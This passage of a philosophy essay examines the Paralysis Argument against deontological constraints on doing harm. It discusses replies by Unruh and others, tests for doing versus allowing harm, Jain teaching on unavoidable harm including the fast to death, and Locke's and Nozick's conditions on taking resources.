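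This permits too much. The driver on his way to save the five doesn't intend to kill the walker either, and her death helps him reach the beach only in that she is in the way. Chappell expects most believers in constraints to want a rule against running her over. The post also mentions a similar 2014 paper by Howard Nye, which argues against relying on double effect here by comparing small harms used as a means with larger harms caused as side effects. If only intended harms counted as interference, Ada could go on smoking Ben out of his hut every evening, as long as she was only trying to keep warm.

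Chappell suspects that people's intuitions about constraints depend mostly on how vivid the harm is. The walker on the road is easy to picture, while a stranger who dies in a car crash 150 years from now is not. This would explain why the Paralysis Argument seems absurd, but it doesn't help believers in constraints, because if vividness is a poor reason to care more about some victims than others, it is also a poor reason to have a special rule about the walker.

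### Whether anyone is worse off

If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, Ada can't harm anyone who would never have existed if she had stayed at home. Her drive gradually changes who exists, so it might seem that there will soon be no one left she can harm, and that the near and foreseeable effects will matter most after all.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many believers in constraints reject this account of harm. They also think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the drive owed their existence to it. This seems to conflict with MacAskill's estimate in his interview that nearly everyone would be a different person within a century or two, but their reply does not depend on the longer estimate. Wiblin and Harris say that about 1.3 per cent of people die in car crashes, which would be roughly 100 million of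 the eight billion or so people alive now. If the drive changes even a small share of those deaths, it will kill thousands of people who would have existed either way.

So the reply still holds, but the objection reduces the penalty. MacAskill and Mogensen note that the earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. But if Ada can harm only people who would have existed anyway, she is responsible only for accidents over the next century or two, and a large enough good in the present might outweigh them.

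Another objection is that, judged before Ada sets out, the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. For each person, now or in the future, it is as easy to imagine a chain of events in which the drive helps them as one in which it hurts them. Ada's own prospects improve, because she will have milk. Economists would call the drive *ex ante* Pareto optimal, where *ex ante* means judged by what people can know beforehand. It seems nobody could reasonably object to it at the time.

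MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of a case they take from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with a computer that won't let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. Yet buying it seems wrong, apparently for the same reason it is wrong to run over the walker on the way to the beach. They add that buying it would seem just as wrong if the law required every vehicle to drive itself, so the problem is not that the town is using a machine to do what a human driver may not.

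In the interview, however, MacAskill was more optimistic about this reply than about any other way of escaping paralysis he discussed, except devoting one's life to the distant future. But accepting it would bring believers in constraints much closer to judging acts by their consequences. Unless they limited it somehow, they would have to allow the ambulance, and perhaps also a lottery that killed a few people for their organs to give everyone a better chance of living.

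Unruh tries to limit it. She first considers an argument rather like Mack's case for elbow room, which is that people could hardly call their bodies their own if they might never do anything risky. She accepts that this allows them to drive, cook and play sport despite a small risk of hurting someone. But the Paralysis Argument makes it nearly certain that a drive will kill people eventually, and Unruh doubts that a permission to take small risks stretches that far. She then turns to three cases about a rock on a motorway bridge:

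- Ann puts a rock on the rail, where it will very probably fall onto the road.
- Ann finds a rock on the rail and leaves it there.
- Ann finds a rock on the rail and replaces it with another one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably do so at a different time.

If Ann's own rock falls on someone, she has done harm, whether she added the rock or swapped it for another. But adding a rock endangers drivers who were safe before, while swapping rocks leaves each driver in as much danger as before. Unruh (2023) thinks a drive to the shop is like the swap. People in future centuries will face some risk of dying in accidents whatever Ada does, and as far as anyone can tell, her drive doesn't increase that risk for any of them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* therefore argues that when an act, judged beforehand, increases nobody's risk, the reason against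 doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

MacAskill and Mogensen multiply all the harm by *k* and then subtract it from the benefit, which leaves a penalty of 1,000 units. On Unruh's view, one should first ask how much the drive changes each person's risk. For each of the million people, the drive has a 0.001 chance of causing a given kind of harm and the same chance of preventing it. The net change in each person's risk is zero, so there is no added risk to multiply by *k*.

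Unruh uses the same idea to explain why the town may not buy the ambulance. She argues that a constraint on doing harm applies to each kind of harm separately, even if a benefit makes up for it. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, though it makes up for this by getting more of them to hospital, whereas the drive doesn't make anyone more likely to be run over. Unruh would allow the town to buy an ordinary extra ambulance, which would cause some accidents, if it also trained its ambulance drivers well enough to prevent as many.

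This answer depends on how we sort harms into kinds. If death is a single kind of harm, the computerised ambulance lowers everyone's risk of it and the town may buy one. If dying in an accident caused by someone who exists because of Ada is a separate kind, her drive raises that risk from zero, and the paralysis returns. Unruh needs a kind in between, such as being hit by a vehicle. That description is natural, but it would be better to have a reason for choosing it that is independent of the cases it is supposed to settle.

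The dice fit Unruh's view quite well. A healthy person who needs no rescue faces a new risk if Ada shakes the box, which could explain why shaking it seems so much worse than driving to the shop. If so, MacAskill and Mogensen's analogy fails where their argument depends on it. The arms dealer is harder for Unruh to explain. The dictator will get the weapons anyway, so the sale doesn't add to the civilians' danger, yet it still seems wrong. Unruh could say that the dealer knowingly joins in a murderous plan, but that is a different objection from the one about risk.

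Unruh offers a strong case against giving distant deaths their full weight, though one might still feel that Ada should mind having killed people, even if she put nobody at greater risk. In Unruh's example, a demon forces someone either to drive to the supermarket or to fire once at a sleeping stranger's hand, using a gun with so many chambers that it will almost certainly not go off. If remote deaths counted in full whenever they were nearly certain, and firing had no remote effects of its own, that person ought to fire at the stranger, which hardly anyone would accept. Giving the distant deaths less weight also fits Ada's outlook, since she wants to leave people alone and has no obvious reason to prefer one unknown set of accidents to another.

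### How strong the asymmetry has to be

The sum assumes that the drive does as much good as harm. That seems right if we count only fatal accidents caused and prevented, but Ada also helps bring about everything else in the new people's lives, including their friendships and meals. If most lives contain far more good than bad, the good she does may be several times the harm. Suppose it is three times the harm and *k* is 2. In the earlier example, she then does 3,000 units of good and 1,000 units of harm. The harm counts double, as 2,000 units, so driving comes out 1,000 units ahead.

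But staying at home is still better. The people who would exist if she stayed in would have friendships and dinners too, so she would allow 3,000 units of good and 1,000 units of harm, with the harm counted only once. The total is 2,000 units, 1,000 more than if she drove. The difference between the two options is always *np(k − 1)*, however good the future is. The objection therefore succeeds only if people may do something that passes the test on its own, even when they have more reason to do nothing. Most believers in constraints think that people needn't always do what they have most reason to do, so they can make this objection. MacAskill and Mogensen would have to show that driving is wrong, not just that staying at home is better.

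Having children raises the issue more sharply, because it is the plainest way to change who exists. Parents know something about the home they can offer, but nothing about what their descendants will do in a thousand years. If the unknown harms are enough to forbid Ada's drive, they are surely enough to forbid having children. Yet most people who believe in constraints think having children is permissible, and many of them have considered the question carefully. One could infer that the asymmetry they believe in is weaker than the Paralysis Argument requires.

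This inference is weaker than it looks, because MacAskill and Mogensen already agree that their opponents don't accept the conclusion. They claim that their opponents' principles lead to it anyway, and a ban on having children would be one more absurd result. The comparison is more useful as a source of replies. David Benatar has argued that it is wrong to have children, partly by treating harms and benefits asymmetrically, and his critics have had to explain how someone can accept an asymmetry and still become a parent. One answer is that people are the best judges of their own lives, and most are glad to be alive despite the harms they suffer. This answers a complaint from the child, but it is a weaker answer to a stranger whom the child runs over, and the Paralysis Argument is mostly about such strangers.

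### A life devoted to the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different answer. Ada's milk is worth too little to outweigh the unforeseeable harms, but some projects, such as preventing an engineered pandemic from wiping out humanity or limiting climate change, aim at benefits just as far-reaching as those harms. Southan's *Summary* of the paper separates the two claims this answer requires. The first, which most believers in constraints accept, is that people may do some harm to produce a disproportionately large benefit. The second is that working tirelessly to improve the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce a benefit that large.

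MacAskill and Mogensen quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A penalty of 1,000 units would hardly matter compared with that.

The drawback is that nearly everything else remains forbidden. Someone who lives this way may buy milk if it keeps her going at work, but not because she likes it in her tea. In MacAskill and Mogensen's words, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." People have often objected that judging acts by their consequences is far too demanding, and have seen constraints as part of a morality that leaves them free to live as they please. MacAskill and Mogensen say that believers in constraints would have to give up this objection. This doesn't trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never thought much of the objection. In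 the abstract of the version published in 2021, they still describe a highly demanding morality of this kind as the most promising response.

But this escape may not work by their own reasoning. A project that makes humanity more likely to survive for a very long time also makes vast suffering more likely, because a long future could turn out terribly. If harms count for more than benefits, they should do so here too. MacAskill and Mogensen insist that a risk one could ignore when a single life was at stake becomes serious when a million are, and a very long future could contain far more people than that.

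How much damage this does depends on *k*. If *k* is 2, a project to prevent extinction passes if its expected good is more than twice its expected harm, and an optimist may well believe that it is. If *k* is 20, she would have to be extremely confident about how the next million years will go. Projects that make a terrible future less likely without making the future longer would be easier to defend, but they also have unforeseeable effects, and their defenders would need good evidence that they do more good than harm.

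Ada can't take this route in any case, because she has no wish to improve the future for anyone, including Ben's descendants. If the Paralysis Argument is sound, she has to stay at home, since the only errands she may run are ones she has no reason to run. Unruh's answer suits her better because it requires only that she make nobody's prospects worse. Under it, she may ask Ben about the weather, but she still has to worry about his lungs, because she knows that the risk she is raising there is his.

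## Doing nothing, and the Jain treatment of unavoidable harm

The Paralysis Argument implies that Ada should stay at home, on the assumption that she only allows whatever happens while she sits still. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this assumption is not always true. If Ada can interfere with Ben by keeping still, staying at home won't necessarily prevent her from interfering with him.

### Interfering with a course of events

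On one common view, doing harm means interfering with a course of events that would otherwise have been harmless, and allowing harm means leaving a harmful course of events alone. Munthe's *The Morality of Interference* (1999) illustrates this with two drownings. In the first, someone holds a woman's head under water while she is swimming safely, and so interferes with events that would have left her alive. In the second, a woman falls in by accident and a bystander refuses to help, letting events that were already leading to her death continue.

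To apply this view, we need to know how events would have gone without interference. The usual method is to imagine the person absent. If the harm would still have happened, she allowed it, and if not, she did it. But there is more than one way to imagine her absent, and the choice can affect the answer when she is lying still.

Suppose Ada lies across the path to the spring and Ben can't get past. If she weren't there, he would have his water, so she is obstructing him. Alan Donagan suggested imagining instead that the person is there but doesn't intervene in the course of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the person asleep or in a trance. Ada would still block the path if she were asleep, so on Donagan's test she merely allows Ben to go thirsty.

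These methods go wrong in other cases too. Shelly Kagan imagined a king who lets his younger brother starve after the brother has squandered his inheritance. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so a test that imagines the king out of existence counts him as a killer, though he only let his brother die. Frances Howard-Snyder described a Gestapo officer who tortures a man to death. If the officer had stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time, so a test that imagines him absent implies that he merely allowed the death. Jonathan Bennett objected to Donagan's test by imagining a man who holds his arm still during a spasm that would otherwise make it hit an alarm button. The test implies that the man keeps the alarm silent, but it is more natural to say that he just refrains from setting it off.

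Comparing Ada's presence with her absence would also convict her wherever she lay, because her body always takes up some room.

Munthe thinks we shouldn't judge people by such comparisons at all. His Principle of Attainability says that what would have happened under some condition can't make a person's behaviour wrong, or more wrong, unless the condition holds or she could bring it about. The bystander could have helped, so the life he would have saved counts against him. But he could not bring it about that he had never existed, or wasn't there, or had no choice to make, so what would have happened in those cases is irrelevant. The usual accounts of interference depend on these conditions, so Munthe concludes that the difference between interfering and not interfering has no moral importance in itself.

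Under this principle, Ben can't complain that he would have more room if Ada had never been born, because she can't do anything about that now. The principle doesn't excuse her for lying across the path, because she can get up. Munthe's larger conclusion is harder to accept. The person who holds the swimmer under does wrong by pushing down on her head, which he could easily stop doing. Imagining the scene without him may only be a rough way of checking that the danger came from him. Munthe allows that someone might explain interference without these comparisons, though he doubts that it would help.

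### Most of the ways one could have moved

For his own test, Bennett considered all the ways a person could have moved at the time, rather than imagining her absent. She made an outcome happen if most of those movements would not have led to it, and allowed it if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug makes it die, because almost anything else she might have done would have left it alive. If she leaves a slug in the path of a car, she allows it to die, because almost anything else she might have done would also have left it there.

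Bennett looked for the least informative fact about a person's behaviour that completes an explanation of the outcome. If a woman goes jogging while a man drowns, her jogging explains his death, but so does the less informative fact that she didn't pull him out. That fact is negative because most of the ways she could have moved are consistent with it, whereas a positive fact would rule most of them out.

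Keeping still is only one of a huge number of things a body can do. So when an outcome depends on someone keeping still, Bennett's test implies that she makes it happen. This seems right in his case Earthquake, where an earthquake throws a person on top of someone else, who will suffocate under her weight unless she moves. If she lies there, she surely kills the other person. MacAskill and Mogensen add that she would have to get off even if lying still would save five other people.

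Bennett's test gives a less plausible result in the case called Explosion. Henry is in a sealed room, and if he stays still, dust will settle, close a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement by Henry would prevent this. The test implies that Henry kills Bill by keeping still, but if he just lies there daydreaming, it sounds better to say that he lets Bill die.

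Warren Quinn supported this verdict with a variant in which Henry is also holding a net. Five people are falling from a great height and will live only if he keeps the net exactly where it is. Quinn thought that Henry may keep still, and MacAskill and Mogensen agree. Since people usually may not kill one person to save five, Henry's keeping still must count as letting Bill die, or at least be morally similar to it. Quinn also reversed the case, so that any movement will trip a motion detector and blow Bill up. Most of the things Henry could do would then lead to Bill's death, so Bennett's test implies that Henry only allows the death if he waves his arm, which is very hard to believe.

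Bennett replied that keeping still decides something important only in carefully rigged situations, so people are used to treating stillness as allowing, even when it isn't. He also suggested that they would see Henry as doing something if he had to sweat and strain to stay still. The net is a problem for this reply, because it seems permissible for Henry to hold it in place however hard he has to strain.

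Howard-Snyder raised a different problem. An assassin shoots a man, knowing that a second assassin will do so if the first hesitates. Most of the things the first assassin could have done would have ended in the man's death, so the test implies that he merely allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard has proposed repairing the test by asking whether the relevant fact about his behaviour would still have held if he had moved in most of the other ways open to him. The relevant fact is that he fired, and he would not have fired if he had done almost anything else, so he counts as having killed the man. But this repair doesn't help with Explosion, because the relevant fact there is that Henry was still, and he would not have been still if he had done almost anything else.

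MacAskill and Mogensen are unsure what makes Earthquake a case of killing. Woollard's account suggests an answer, because it ties doing harm to imposing on what belongs to someone else. The person on top is pressing on another person's chest, whereas Henry isn't touching Bill or anything of Bill's. On this account, Ada does no harm by sitting on a rock that nobody owns or needs. Whether she does harm by lying across the path may depend on whether Ben has a right to use it. Bennett's test is no easier to apply to the path case. Ada could wave her arms, roll her head or wriggle her toes and still be in the way, so the verdict depends on how we count movements.

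Bennett's test has a more surprising result when we apply it to the distant future. If Ada sits at home, a particular history will follow that would not have followed from anything else she could have done. On Bennett's test, she makes that history happen, just as she would make a different one happen by driving to the shop, so she would have no reason to prefer sitting still.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a person can make a whole history happen without making each event in it happen. Suppose three events will happen if Ada sits still. Each of her other options leads to only two of them, and each event is missing from a third of those options. Any one event would still have happened under most of her options, so she allows it. But all three happen only if she sits still, so she makes the combination happen.

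The example is sound, but real history probably doesn't work that way. If almost everyone in the distant future will owe their existence to exactly what Ada does today, as the Paralysis Argument suggests, then almost anything else she could do would prevent each of them from existing, not just the whole group. On Bennett's test, she would make each of them exist by sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen are not totally confident that their argument supports immobility, but they suspect that if it doesn't, it requires something nearly as bad, such as "assenting to every impulse, never planning, never intending."

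### When every option breaks the rule

Earthquake shows that staying still can harm someone, but not that it always does. Ada can usually find a place where she isn't suffocating anyone. The rule forbids all her options only if taking up space counts as interference.

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person is obliged to do something only if she can do it. On that broad definition Ada can't avoid interfering, so she can't be obliged never to interfere.

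This doesn't refute any single prohibition, because Ada can avoid lighting the fire, and she can avoid lying on the beach. But she can't avoid all her options at once. To get a contradiction, we must also assume that if she ought to avoid each of several things, she ought to avoid all of them together. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that Ada is in a real dilemma and will do wrong whatever she does. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

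If Ada accepts that "ought" implies "can", she could drop the rule, but non-interference is her only value, so she would have nothing to replace it with. She could instead change the rule to require as little interference as possible. She can obey that rule if she can tell whether smoke in Ben's hut interferes more or less than a blocked path.

She could also keep the original rule as a definition of interference and add that some interference is excused, as Mulkeen does for people with no reasonable alternative. Taking up space would still interfere with Ben, but nobody could blame her for it. The excuse covers only interference she could not have avoided by choosing differently, so she still has to compare her options.

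Dying would not help much either. Her body would still be lying on the beach, and Ben would have to bury it.

### Living beings in water, air and earth

Jains, who follow an Indian religious tradition, have thought about unavoidable harm for more than two thousand years, and they count far more victims than Ben does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), the tradition's only surviving teaching is that of Mahavira, whose traditional dates begin in 599 BCE. Jains believe that every living thing has a soul and that a soul's actions attract karma, a kind of matter that sticks to it and draws it into a new body after death. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jain Philosophy* explains that even good karma has this effect. A soul can therefore escape rebirth only by getting rid of all its karma.

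Jains rank living things by how many senses they have. Human beings, birds and fish have five. Flies and bees lack hearing, ants also lack sight, and worms have only touch and taste. Plants have only touch, and so do beings whose bodies consist of earth, water, air or fire. The *Akaranga Sutra*, an early text on how monks and nuns should live, compares injuring earth beings to striking a blind man who cannot see the wound, because they feel the injury but don't show it.

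If this is true, people can hardly do anything without harming something. A vegetarian diet harms fewer beings with several senses, but it still harms plants. Walking through a flooded street harms beings in the water, so Jain monks and nuns may stay indoors during heavy monsoon rain, even though they then can't collect food and have to fast. Even the Jain rite of confession requires people to move and speak, so it begins with penance for the harm that performing it will cause.

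Jain ethics is about injury, not about every difference one being makes to another, so Jains wouldn't worry about Ada's winning the ferry post. But they accept that nobody can live in a body without harming others, which is very like the argument's main difficulty.

### Injury as careless activity

The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a short handbook of Jain doctrine by Umasvati from about the second to fifth century CE, defines injury in a way that makes this difficulty easier to live with. S. A. Jain's *Reality English Translation of Sarvarthasiddhi* translates the definition as "The severance of vitalities out of passion is injury." The vitalities are ten powers that keep a being alive, such as the senses, breathing and speech. One-sensed beings have four, and rational beings with five senses have all ten.

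In his sixth-century commentary on the handbook, the monk Pujyapada explains that destroying these powers is not wicked in itself. He quotes a scripture about a monk who crushes a small insect despite walking carefully. In the version of the verse in Johnson and Bhargav's *Harmless Soul*, the monk does not incur even "the slightest bondage", meaning that no karma sticks to his soul.

According to a passage Vijay K. Jain translates in *Tattvartha Sutra*, someone who acts carelessly out of passion commits injury whether or not anything dies. He injures himself, and whether he also injures others is "immaterial".

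The key word in the definition is *pramatta*, which comes from *pramada*. Pujyapada took it to refer to passion. Johnson and Bhargav call this reading tendentious, because *pramada* ordinarily means heedlessness or negligence, and the earliest Jain texts emphasise being physically careful. An old list in *Jainism Some Essays* gives some support to both readings. Its six kinds of *pramada* include passion and arrogance, but also sleep, gambling and laziness about inspecting things.

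The dispute matters because different people are at fault under each reading. A monk who feels no anger or greed is still careless in the ordinary sense if he doesn't look where he is going, while an angry monk might be extremely careful about where he steps.

Sanghavi and Dixit, in *Tattvartha Sutra*, discuss someone who accidentally kills a person while trying to rescue him from danger. Outwardly, this is violence, but it is a moral defilement only if the feeling behind it is bad. They also raise the objection that if carelessness makes violence a defilement, it is puzzling that the *Tattvartha Sutra* mentions killing in the definition at all. A sensible reason for mentioning it is that carelessness would hardly matter if there were nothing to harm.

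### Vows and rules of care

Jain monks and nuns take five vows: non-violence, truthfulness, taking only what others give them, chastity and detachment from possessions. Householders take lesser versions. Their vow of non-violence forbids deliberately killing creatures that can move, but allows for the harm they do to plants and elemental beings while cooking, building or earning a living. Monks and nuns try to avoid that harm too.

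The *Dasaveyaliya*, an early text for monks, describes how to perform ordinary activities without attracting bad karma. In Leumann and Schubring's translation, *Dasveyaliya Sutta*, a monk should walk, stand, sit, lie down, eat and speak "carefully". He should check his body, clothes, bowl and broom for insects and remove them gently.

Jain texts also give detailed rules for how a monk should take care. In verses included in JainWorld's *Practical Right Contuct*, a monk must walk in daylight on a trodden path, looking about two yards ahead, and avoid harsh words and backbiting. He may eat only food that someone else has given him, and only if he did not prepare it, have it prepared or approve of its preparation. Law's *Some Jaina Canonical Sutras* describes further rules for collecting food, such as keeping away from water, pits, uneven ground and any cow that has just calved.

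A lecture on carefulness in Jacobi's translation, *Jaina Sutras 02 Uttaradhyayan Sutra and Sutrakritang Sutra*, says that a careful monk "should wander about, giving no offence to any creature". It does not treat sitting still as the normal way to avoid harm.

The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *The Jain Tradition* reprints a case like Ada's fire from the *Akaranga Sutra*. A householder sees a monk shivering and asks whether his senses are troubling him. The monk says he is only cold, but he may not light a fire or have anyone light one for him. If the householder lights one anyway, the monk should tell him not to.

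Jain monks can avoid lighting fires and cooking only because householders do both. If everyone became a monk, they would all starve. Monks may accept only food that wasn't prepared for them, so a monk can say that the family would have cooked anyway, but a family that often gives food to monks presumably cooks more than it needs. Jains don't expect householders to reduce harm as much as monks do, and householders accept that the additional harm they do leaves them further from liberation.

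In this system, complete inactivity comes at the very end. The last verses of the passage in the *Dasaveyaliya* describe a person who has gained self-control, left home and reached perfect knowledge. He then stops the functions of his body, destroys the rest of his karma and attains perfection. Law calls this stage the "motionless condition of the body". Johnson and Bhargav quote S. A. Jain's remark that, from the ultimate point of view, every activity is undesirable because it brings in karma, but that from the ordinary point of view some activities are better than others. So Jain teaching partly agrees that the ideal is to do nothing. But a beginner who sat down and stopped moving would still have his passions and his karma.

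### The fast to death

Sallekhana is a religious fast to death. MacAskill and Mogensen mention it, without recommending it, as a precedent for their conclusion that people should do as little as possible. They describe it as sitting motionless until one starves, an "ultimate act of passivity" that ensures one harms no living being. They cite the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, according to which Jains regard such a death as the only way to be sure of doing no harm.

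Avoiding harm is only part of the purpose of sallekhana, the Jain fast to death. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive connects the fast with non-violence, because someone who stops eating no longer destroys living things for food. Vallely (2016) describes a self-willed and fully conscious death as an ideal in the Jain tradition. Pujyapada, in S. A. Jain's translation, explains sallekhana as making both the body and the passions thin by gradually giving up what feeds them as death approaches.

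Avoiding harm is not the only aim of Jain teaching, which doesn't tell healthy young people to stop eating, even though every extra year of meals causes more harm. Pujyapada compares the body to a merchant's storehouse. The merchant tries to protect the building when it is in danger, and if he can't save it, he at least saves the goods. In the same way, people should look after their bodies while they can, because living in a body lets them keep their vows. When they can no longer save the body, they try to save the virtues they have stored there.

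The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive says that Jains most often ask to begin the fast when they have a terminal illness. Monks and nuns could also do so if blindness, severe drought or an inability to walk for alms would force them to break their vows. Soni (1998) writes in *Jaina philosophy* that the fast often speeds up a death already under way.

"Passivity" is also a misleading word for the fast, because reaching its final stillness takes a great deal of deliberate effort. A person needs permission from a teacher, who has to judge whether she is ready. She confesses her faults, asks others to forgive her and forgives them, then gives up food gradually and water last. For monks and nuns, preparation has traditionally included long fasts over twelve years.

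A Jain who undertakes sallekhana, a fast to death, still harms other beings. The fast can last for weeks, and by Jain standards she harms beings in the air as long as she breathes. After death, unless she has destroyed all her karma, her soul enters another body and starts harming things again. Starving oneself out of despair would make rebirth more likely, because the person's passions would attract more karma. According to a verse in *The Sacred Books of the Jainas*, a person who kills himself out of passion, by such means as fire, water, poison or weapons, is guilty of suicide. Jains hold that sallekhana is different because it is free from passion.

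Not everyone accepts this distinction. A court in Rajasthan banned the fast in August 2015, but according to Vallely, India's Supreme Court made it legal again on the last day of that month. An outsider may reasonably say that a person who knowingly starves herself is ending her life, however calm she is. But MacAskill and Mogensen's description is still inaccurate. Their conclusion implies that Ada should stop acting today, while Jains teach that she should look after her health and watch where she walks.

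### Whether carefulness is enough

A careful monk and a careless one may both crush an insect, killing it in either case. One might suspect that Jains have only moved the blame for unavoidable harm from what people do to how they feel about it, without solving the problem.

This underrates the rules of care. A monk who looks two yards ahead will crush fewer insects than one who doesn't, whatever either of them feels. The rules are also consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can live without harming anything, but a monk can keep to trodden paths and check his bowl. If he does all this and an insect still dies, it makes sense to say that he has done what he ought.

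The suspicion is fairer if injury depends on passion. Two monks could then take the same walk with the same care and each crush an insect, and only the one who felt angry would commit injury. This makes sense within Jainism, where passion binds karma to the soul and the monk is trying to free himself, but it doesn't explain what it means to leave others alone. If Ada smokes Ben out of his hut, learning that she was calm won't make him feel any less disturbed.

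Being careful also isn't enough to decide which risks are worth taking. A monk could avoid crushing insects on the way to a village by staying away. He goes because he needs food, and he needs food because he is trying to reach liberation. When the streets flood, he decides that even a careful walk would do too much harm. He weighs harm against his purpose, and the householder weighs it against different purposes, but Ada has no purpose of her own to weigh it against.

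Ada can still learn from the monk which harms to worry about. Over a lifetime of walking he will certainly crush some insects, however carefully he looks, and he doesn't know which ones. But he must not step on an insect he can see. Ben, coughing in his hut, is like that insect. A careful Ada would check the wind before lighting her fire, but she would still need a reason to light it.

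## Using what others could have used

Ada can keep her smoke away from Ben by checking the wind, but she still burns wood that he could have burned. According to the resource strand of the argument, burning that wood is enough to interfere with him.

Ada can use a thing in several ways, some of which limit Ben more than others. She occupies a rock while she sits on it, and she consumes a log by burning it. She appropriates the rock if she announces that it is hers and that Ben must keep off it even while she is asleep in her hut.

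Appropriating, unlike sitting or burning, changes what Ben is permitted to do rather than what he is physically able to do. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, used Hohfeld's terms to say that everyone is at liberty to use a thing until someone appropriates it, and afterwards nobody else is. Spafford, in *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, adds that such a moral change has no physical effects of its own. If Ben ignores Ada's announcement and sits on the rock anyway, he loses nothing, so he is worse off only if he respects her claim.

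Ada could give up appropriating altogether. If she wants only to leave others alone, she has no need to keep Ben off a rock she isn't using. But she can't give up occupying, and she would starve if she gave up consuming.

### Plenty and scarcity

Using something finite need not limit anyone much. Nozick pointed out that if he appropriates a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island, nobody else may do as they like with that grain, but they have plenty of others to do the same things with.

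David Hume made a similar point about rules of property in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought people would never have come up with such rules if nature had supplied everyone with as much as they could want of everything. I would have no reason to call a thing mine if I could easily replace it with another just as good when someone took it. He observed that nobody does an injustice by using air or water lavishly, and that people treat land the same way where it is fertile and few people live. He thought the rules also give way at the other extreme, after a shipwreck or in a famine, when keeping to them would mean dying.

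Hume explained the rules of property by their usefulness to society, which Ada doesn't value. But she can still use his observation about abundance. If Ben can easily get something just as good, it is hard to argue that she has limited him.

This covers much of what she does. Looking at the sea takes nothing from Ben, and he can use the path to the headland while she does, unless it gets crowded. Many people can use such things at once, so she would limit him only by fencing them off. He won't miss a cupful from the spring either, but if she appropriated the spring, he would lose all the water it will ever produce.

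Trees grow back too, though slowly. Suppose the island's wood produces twenty new trees a year. If Ada fells five and Ben fells ten, the wood gains five trees a year. If they fell twelve each, it loses four. Either of them could have taken twelve without shrinking the wood if the other had taken no more than eight, so it is hard to say which of them is limiting the other.

Particular places are scarce even on an empty island. There may be miles of beach, but only one dry spot beside the spring. Ada can reduce the problem by moving on when she has finished, but while she is there, Ben has to use a worse spot.

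### Enough, and as good, for others

John Locke proposed a test for when a person may take something scarce. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he tried to explain how people could come to own parts of a world that God had given to everyone in common. He held that a man owns his labour and so comes to own whatever he mixes it with, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Locke compared this to drinking from a river, where nobody could think himself injured by another man's long drink if he still had the whole river left.

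The claim about mixing labour is hard to defend. Nozick asked whether someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes his tomato juice. But Locke's condition doesn't depend on that claim, and the condition matters more to Ada because it offers a way to take things while still leaving other people alone.

People often say that the condition held when land was plentiful but no longer does. Nozick discussed an argument that if the condition fails now, it can never have allowed anyone to acquire permanent property. To illustrate with numbers instead of Nozick's letters, suppose there are ten plots of land and eleven people, who arrive one at a time and each want a plot.

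Suppose ten people each take one of ten plots, one after another, and an eleventh finds none left. The tenth person, by taking the last plot, failed to leave enough and as good for others, and so had no right to take it. That means the ninth person, by taking hers, left the tenth unable to take a plot rightfully, so she did wrong too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth person and so on back to the first, who took one plot while nine others lay empty.

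Nozick thought this argument overlooked a distinction. When Ada appropriates a plot, Ben may lose the chance to appropriate it himself, and he may also lose the use of it. The regress depends on the lost chance. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, which ignores that loss and requires only that people who can no longer use the thing freely are not worse off overall as a result. Under this condition, the tenth person cannot complain merely that there is nothing she may appropriate, as long as she still has land she can use.

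The weaker condition stops the regress, but it is stricter than it sounds. Before anyone owns a plot, eleven people share ten plots, or about 0.91 each. After the first person takes a whole plot, the other ten share nine, or 0.90 each. After the fifth, six people share five plots, and after the ninth, two people share one. So even the first taker crowds the rest slightly. Nobody would crowd anyone if each person took only ten-elevenths of a plot, but that would no longer work if a twelfth person arrived.

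If crowding counts as a loss, people may take whole plots only if something makes up for it. Nozick thought something usually does. Owners tend to use land more productively, try new ideas, and save some resources for later. Unpopular people also have a better chance of finding work when there are many employers. He offered these benefits only as evidence that people who own nothing are no worse off, not as proof that property is good for society on the whole. Someone whose taking would leave others worse off could also compensate them.

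The condition still applies to owners after they acquire something. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, the owner of the remaining one may not charge whatever he likes. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave.

With this condition, Nozick in effect treats harming people, rather than limiting their options, as interference. If Ada fences a plot and Ben eats better as a result, she has removed one of his options without making him worse off. Someone who thinks that limiting is already interference will reject this change, just as Ben may refuse a fish as compensation for the smoke in his hut.

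### Worse off than what

Anyone who accepts the weaker condition still needs a baseline. Nozick asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" He said the question needed more investigation than he could give it. In practice, his baseline seems to have been a world in which everything stays open to everyone. He thought people in such a world would be so poor that private property would almost never leave anyone worse off, except in a catastrophe or on a desert island.

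Suppose Ada and Ben both pick fruit in an unowned orchard, and Ben picks 100 baskets a year. Ada fences the orchard, prunes the trees, and gives Ben 110 baskets a year to work for her. He gets ten more than he did when the orchard was open, so she meets the condition. But if he had fenced it first, he might have had 160. And if Ada had never existed, he would have had the trees to himself and picked 140.

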